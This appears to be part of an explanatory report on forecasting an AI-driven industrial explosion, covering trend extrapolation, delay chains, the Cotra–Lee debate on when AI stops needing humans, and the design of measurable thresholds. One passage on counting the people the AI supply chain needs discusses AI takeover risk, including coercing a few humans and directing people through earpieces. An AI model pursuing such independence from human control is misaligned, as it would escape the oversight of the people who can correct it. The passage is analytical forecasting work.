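An apparent slowdown in AI research needs more checking than one in steel or electricity output. Test scores flatten when models reach the top of a test, and progress looks slower than it is when developers don't release their best models. Before concluding that research had slowed, an analyst would need new tests that the best models often fail and access to unreleased models.

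## Setting thresholds and timelines

An indicator becomes a forecast when someone attaches a level, a date and a probability to it. For example, "there is a 60% chance that factories will make a million humanoids in 2029" is much easier to prove wrong than "humanoid production will grow fast." Forecasters have four main ways to arrive at such a date: extrapolating a trend, comparing with past demand shocks, adding up delays, and starting from an earlier event.

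### Extrapolating a trend

If a quantity doubles every *D* years, it grows from its present level *N* to a target *M* in

*D* × log₂(*M* / *N*) years.

Denain and Rivière put humanoid production at 16,000 in 2025. Reaching a million a year would take almost exactly six doublings. Production would reach that level in 2028 at their doubling time of six months, or in 2031 if it doubled once a year. An error in the starting level matters less, which helps because counts of humanoids differ by about a factor of two. If factories made only 8,000 in 2025, the target would be just one doubling further away.

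Extrapolation assumes that a growth rate will persist, and the resulting forecast depends heavily on the period from which that rate is taken. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who disagree about AI tend to extrapolate different stretches of history. Those who expect slow change point to the past 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew at a steady rate of about 2% a year even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Those who expect explosive growth point to the past 10,000 years, because growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and has accelerated since. Estimates of output in the ancient world are very rough, however.

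### Comparing with past demand shocks

Past trends are of little use for predicting what would happen if robots suddenly became much more useful. Forecasters can instead use growth rates from earlier surges in demand. In Denain and Rivière's closest comparisons, these surges multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If machine-tool output were growing by 5% a year, a surge of that size would raise its annual growth factor from 1.05 to between 1.47 and 2.31. Output would then grow tenfold in 2.8 to 6 years, instead of 47.

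The timeline starts when the shock arrives, and earlier surges can't show when that will be. Forecasting a particular year therefore requires a separate estimate of when robots will become good enough to cause the shock. It also requires assuming that demand will last, since wartime production dropped sharply as soon as the orders stopped. Denain and Rivière treat satellites, the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, and the surges of the Covid years as more distant comparisons. A forecaster who gave these the same weight as the other cases might get a different range.

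### Adding up delays

Some steps take time no matter how much money a company has. To find the earliest possible date, a forecaster adds up the time needed for steps that must happen one after another. Where steps can run in parallel, the forecaster counts only the longest chain.

Suppose a robot maker needs four months for permits, nine to build a factory and three to get the production line working. Training the staff takes six months but can happen during construction, so the factory is ready after 16 months. The company's gearbox supplier starts expanding at the same time and needs 18 months. The first robots therefore come after 18 months, and halving the construction time would not bring that date forward.

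Denain and Rivière apply this reasoning to a shock at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed humanoid production before the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible if gearbox output expands quickly and new factories open on schedule, compared with the 10 to 30 million they estimate from past demand shocks. The gap is modest in terms of time, since a threefold difference is 1.6 doublings, which would take less than a year at the growth rates they consider.

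The total is better read as a "no earlier than" date than as a best guess, because steps overrun more often than they finish early. If three parallel steps each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is 51%. The list also leaves out delays that nobody foresaw.

### Starting from an earlier event

The remaining method splits the forecast in two. A forecaster first estimates when AI will automate AI research, then how many years later it will automate the production of chips, power and robots. For each possible date of the first event, the forecaster multiplies its probability by the chance that production follows in the time left, then adds the results.

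For the first step, Ryan Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). The table rounds this to 30%. The other numbers are invented.

| Research automated at the end of | Chance | Production follows by end of 2032, short lag | Production follows by end of 2032, long lag |
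|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 2032, later or never | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall chance of automated production | – | 29% | 4% |

Two people who agree completely about AI research can therefore differ by a factor of seven about industry. Cotra leans towards a short lag. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She added that such systems might then need a year or two to control enough machinery to make more of themselves, at first with human labour.

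The length of the second step depends on when the first is complete. Cotra expects that if the abilities needed for production take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will have automated much of the supply chain by then, which would make the last step quick. A forecast should therefore use a shorter lag for 2030 than for 2028, but the table does not.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

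This kind of forecast is only as clear as the definition of the earlier event. Cotra took part in a conference panel whose moderator asked who expected AI that "can do everything humans can do" by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands, yet eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on the apparent contradiction, they fell back on doubts about what artificial general intelligence means.

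The newsletter Planned Obsolescence notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. It proposes three milestones based on a thought experiment that compares what a sector of the economy achieves with people and AI together (*Y*), with AI alone (*Y*ᴀ) and with people alone (*Y*ʜ).

- Adequacy: AI alone makes at least some progress (*Y*ᴀ > 0).
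- Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people (*Y*ᴀ > *Y*ʜ).
- Supremacy: the sector would do better without people (*Y*ᴀ > *Y*).

Farming shows why adequacy is a demanding standard. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because machines cannot run a farm by themselves. In chess, computers passed supremacy long ago, so a person who teams up with one can at best agree with all its moves.

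Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. She considers this somewhat beyond parity, but that is true only if the company would lose more pace without AI than without its staff. If it could keep 90% of its pace without AI and 80% without its staff, it would pass the 25% test without having reached parity. This may never happen at an AI company, but a written threshold should exclude it.

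She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, the makers of their equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI.

| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, possibly already passed | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | After adequacy, as AI and robots spread through the supply chain |
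| Supremacy | Within a year of parity | Later still |

The date for research parity comes from Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), which also gives Greenblatt's estimate of early 2031. Elicit itself suggests "perhaps 2032" for automating the whole production chain. The dates for production adequacy are Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI, a very similar milestone.

Adequacy is hard to use as a threshold because AI could reach it without anyone noticing. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just manage it. Factory owners have even less reason to test whether a plant can run without its workers. A partial substitute would be the longest time a plant runs with nobody inside and nobody controlling it remotely. Progress from one night to a weekend and then to a month would be easy to record.

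### When AI could do without people

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with all the chips, power stations, mines and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Even very capable AI could fail to meet this definition if people still maintained the power stations by hand, because it might lose electricity before it could build replacements.

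In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, give forecasts that differ by decades. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Waiting would be a slow way to settle this, so earlier signs are much more useful. Suppose someone finds the two forecasts equally credible today and takes Lee's chance for the first ten years to be 3%. After ten years without self-sufficient AI, that person should still give Cotra's forecast about one chance in three (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.97) = 0.34).

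Lee bases his case on experience with robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's wheeled delivery robots carrying lunch at four miles an hour at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects the obstacles were reliability, repairs, the need for human help and thin margins, rather than the lack of a technical breakthrough.

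He makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Getting there requires cutting failures a hundredfold, which is about 6.6 halvings. That takes just under seven years if failures halve every year, and about 20 years if they halve every three years.

Once a robot has all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. That is roughly what annual doubling from a small start would give. In an example Cotra uses, factories make 1,000 robots in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. At that rate, the total passes 100 million in the 17th year and a billion in the 20th, if none wear out. Starting from 16,000 and doubling every six months would take seven to nine years. Much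 of the disagreement about scale therefore depends on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the trend.

Cotra thinks they probably do, because she believes humanoids are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If she's right, robots that factories already produce would become useful with better AI. Lee doubts the bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two and need repairs within days.

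A fairly simple experiment could help separate the two explanations. If a skilled person can do a job by steering a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and the robot mainly lacks the right software. If the person fails too, the problem is in the body or the remote connection. Testing the robot's durability would take longer.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it will be profitable, or that AI will become good enough at learning by trial and error to work it out. Lee is less sure about the payoff, because he suspects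 that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly for repairs.

Profit is a good reason to expect companies to automate chip plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is a weaker reason to expect automation at the thousands of companies that supply those plants. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do many of those jobs at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. That may happen, but it assumes that robots can learn physical skills from data about as easily as language models learned these skills, and recordings of physical work are scarce.

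Cotra is probably too optimistic about how quickly AI will be adopted. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough, partly because AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. But despite the AI industry's enthusiasm, gas turbines already have waits of up to five years, and Texas stopped approving grid connections for large data centres in August 2026.

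Both named signs that would change their minds over the next two or three years.

| Sign | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Wants a yearly measure of improvement, and to know whether $100 million could build a great hand | Clumsy hands would matter less if robots were cheap and reliable |
| Number of humanoids | Wants to follow the production rate | A rapid rise, even in mediocre robots, would suggest that he is wrong |
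| Cost and repairs | – | Faster progress than he expects would bring his dates forward |
| General-purpose robot software | Stagnation would push her dates back | Faster progress in what humanoids can do would bring his dates forward |
| Automation of chip plants and power production | Expects robots of any kind to take over more tasks within a few years | Expects specialised robots to leave 1 to 5% of the work to people |

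The last row matters most because Cotra and Lee could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose that by 2029 chip plants are full of new specialised machines but hardly anyone buys humanoids. Cotra would conclude that the supply chain is automating on schedule, while Lee would conclude that people are keeping the small, awkward tasks that machines can't do, which is why he expects a long delay. They would have to agree on how to measure the work still left to people before the data arrive.

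None of these signs would give much warning of another path that Cotra takes seriously. Very intelligent AI might direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological self-replicating machines without first building huge numbers of robots. Lee thinks this new kind of technology could take decades to develop. If it came quickly, factory statistics might show nothing unusual beforehand.

### Counting the people AI still needs

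Cotra's own proposal is to map the whole AI supply chain and estimate how many people it can't do without. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. She wants to track the number because it bears on the risk of an AI takeover. A system that depended on a thousand people rather than a million could manage with a few who were willing or coerced, without the cooperation of a large part of society.

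She finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day support a large AI population with the help of only thousands of people. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. He does accept a weaker milestone, which is AI that could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces. That might arrive a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

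Nobody has published such a count, but input-output tables could provide a first version. Take the two industries from the example of the network-adjusted capital share, and suppose that industry 1 employs 4 people per million dollars of output and industry 2 employs 10. Counting suppliers, the jobs behind a million dollars' worth of each industry's goods are

*n*₁ = 4 + 0.5*n*₂

*n*₂ = 10 + 0.2*n*₁

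which gives *n*₁ = 10 and *n*₂ = 12. If industry 1 automated all its own jobs, *n*₁ would fall only to 5.6. As with the capital share, a full count would also have to add the people who make the machines and buildings.

However, the number of people employed can differ from the number needed. A chip plant with 1,000 employees might run for a week with 200 of them, but not for a year, so the count should specify a period. It should also separate specialists from people whom AI could direct, because losing a few hundred engineers could stop production sooner than losing a million drivers. Since the AI industry is growing, it makes sense to publish the number of people per gigawatt of data centres as well as the total.

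Even a rough count would make Cotra's forecast easier to test before 2036. If the count is 20 million today, reaching 1,000 takes 14.3 halvings, or one every eight and a half months for ten years. If AI production also grew tenfold, the number of people per unit would have to halve about every seven months. The decline does not have to be this steady, because general-purpose robots could replace most of the people near the end. But if the count had barely moved by 2031, her forecast would require an extremely fast decline over the next five years.

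### Writing a threshold that others can judge

A usable threshold names a data series and its publisher, such as the Federal Reserve's index of machinery output, and specifies the level to be reached, the averaging period, and the date for judging the result. "Robots will transform American manufacturing by 2030" is too vague, because two honest people could look at the same factories and disagree about whether it came true.

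Annual averages are a sensible default for monthly series. They remove seasonal swings and most of the effect of strikes and storms, but it takes longer to tell whether a threshold has been met.

Measuring growth from the highest earlier annual average prevents a recovery from a recession from counting as a gain. Requiring the growth to continue for a second year helps exclude one-off spikes, such as a burst of orders before a tariff takes effect.

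Revisions are harder to handle. The first published figure allows a quick verdict but may be wrong, as when the Federal Reserve more than halved its estimate of growth in business equipment in 2026. A final figure may take years. One solution is to announce a provisional verdict based on the first figure and a binding one based on the figure available 18 months later, which stands even if that figure is revised again. The threshold should refer to growth rates rather than index levels, because agencies periodically reset an index to 100.

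Definitions and sources can change too. A robot federation might start counting smaller humanoids, or an association might stop publishing, as the gear manufacturers' association did. The threshold should specify the definition in use on the day of writing and name a substitute source. If neither remains usable, declaring the question void is better than arguing about it later.

With these rules, the vague prediction might become: "The Federal Reserve's machinery output index will average at least 44% higher in 2030 than in any year up to 2028, with growth of at least 10% in both 2029 and 2030, according to figures available on 1 July 2032." The 44% is equivalent to two years of growth at 20%.

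High thresholds are better for confirming an industrial explosion, and low ones are better for ruling it out. Suppose an analyst gives an explosion a 10% chance of starting by 2030. An indicator might have a 60% chance of crossing a high threshold if an explosion starts and a 3% chance if it doesn't. Crossing the threshold would then raise the analyst's estimate to 69%, and missing it would lower the estimate to 4%. For a low threshold, the chances might be 90% and 30%. Crossing that threshold would raise the estimate only to 25%, but missing it would lower the estimate to less than 2%.

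### Robotics questions on Metaculus

Alongside their study in April 2026, Denain and Rivière and the website Metaculus, which combines predictions from its users, released a series of questions about the future of robotics. Robotics questions on Metaculus in July 2026 included these three.

| Question | Forecast in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will a country's armed forces use at least 5,000 quadruped robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 40% |
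| When will robots on the market be able to build a personal computer on their own? | 12 February 2030 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks cost $20,000 by 2030? | 74% |

Only 23 people had made predictions on the quadruped question. The question is a weak measure of production, because 5,000 quadrupeds is just 6% of the number that factories made in 2025. The main uncertainty is whether armies will find them useful. One commenter pointed out that tens of thousands of other unmanned ground vehicles were already in use, and another that quadrupeds struggle in mud.

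Building a computer is a better test of skill because it requires handling several parts at once with millimetre precision. But standard parts make it easier than most repair work, and a first success would not show how many robots could do it or at what cost. Lee estimates that mass deployment will come 10 to 20 years after a working prototype. If the first robot to build a computer counted as that prototype, mass deployment would come between 2040 and 2050. But it would probably fall well short of Lee's standard, which is a robot with all the physical abilities of a person.

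The price question shows how wording can influence a forecast. Metaculus's reasons for a high probability include the fact that many robots already cost less than $20,000 and uncertainty about the criteria for deciding the answer. Some of the 74% may therefore reflect a guess that the judges will be generous about what counts as learning a new task.

### An illustrative set of thresholds

The example thresholds below show how the rules might work for several indicators of an industrial explosion. Nobody has tested these thresholds against past data.

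| Indicator | Recent reading | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US machinery output | Up 6.9% in the year to September 2026 | Growth of 20% a year for two years, measured from the previous peak |
| US manufacturing capacity, without high-technology industries | About 1% expected for all manufacturing in 2026 | Growth of 8% a year for three years |
| Industrial electricity use in a rich country, outside the AI supply chain | World industrial use expected to grow by 2.3% a year to 2035 | Growth of 10% a year for three years, with total industrial energy use also rising |
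| Typical time from groundbreaking to first output | Just over one year to 3.6 years for large data centres | Half the 2024–2026 level for three kinds of building, two of them unrelated to AI |
| Hours of human work per industrial robot, including suppliers | No regular series | A fall of 50% in three years for robots of the same specification |

The first three thresholds rely on existing statistics, though separating out the AI supply chain would take extra work. A war could also cause all three to be crossed, so crossing them would not be enough to identify AI as the cause. The last two come closer to measuring how the work is done, but somebody would have to start collecting the data now to have a baseline. An analyst could treat one crossing as a reason to investigate, and crossings in output, electricity and hours of work together as strong evidence of AI-driven change.

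### How long an alarm would take

Even a well-written threshold reacts late. Suppose that an industry's output normally grows by 1% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that an alarm goes off when growth reaches the 95th percentile of this normal range. The alarm line is

1 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 4.3%,

so AI has to add about 3.3 points to move average growth up to the line. If it adds 0.5 points at first and its contribution doubles every year, this takes log₂(3.29 / 0.5) ≈ 2.7 years. If the contribution doubles every four months, it takes 0.9 years.

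When average growth reaches the line, the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because random variation can push growth to either side. For a 95% chance, AI would have to add 6.6 points to growth, which takes one more doubling. If less noisy data cut the standard deviation from 2 points to 1, average growth would reach the line one doubling earlier.

Averaging adds to the delay. When growth is speeding up, a twelve-month growth rate understates the current pace because it averages over the past year. Publication adds about 15 days for American factory output and about nine months for global robot statistics.

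| | Contribution doubles every year | Contribution doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Current growth reaches the line | 2.7 years | 0.9 years |
| Growth over twelve months reaches the line | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| The figure appears, 15 days later | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| The figure appears, nine months later | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |
| AI's contribution by then, after 15 days | 4.7 points | 8.5 points |
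| AI's contribution by then, after nine months | 7.7 points | 37 points |

If AI's contribution to growth doubles every year, analysts could manage with annual statistics published nine months late. If it doubles every four months, those statistics would first alert them when AI was already adding 37 percentage points a year to growth. A monthly series published with a 15-day delay would have alerted them when the contribution was less than a quarter of that.
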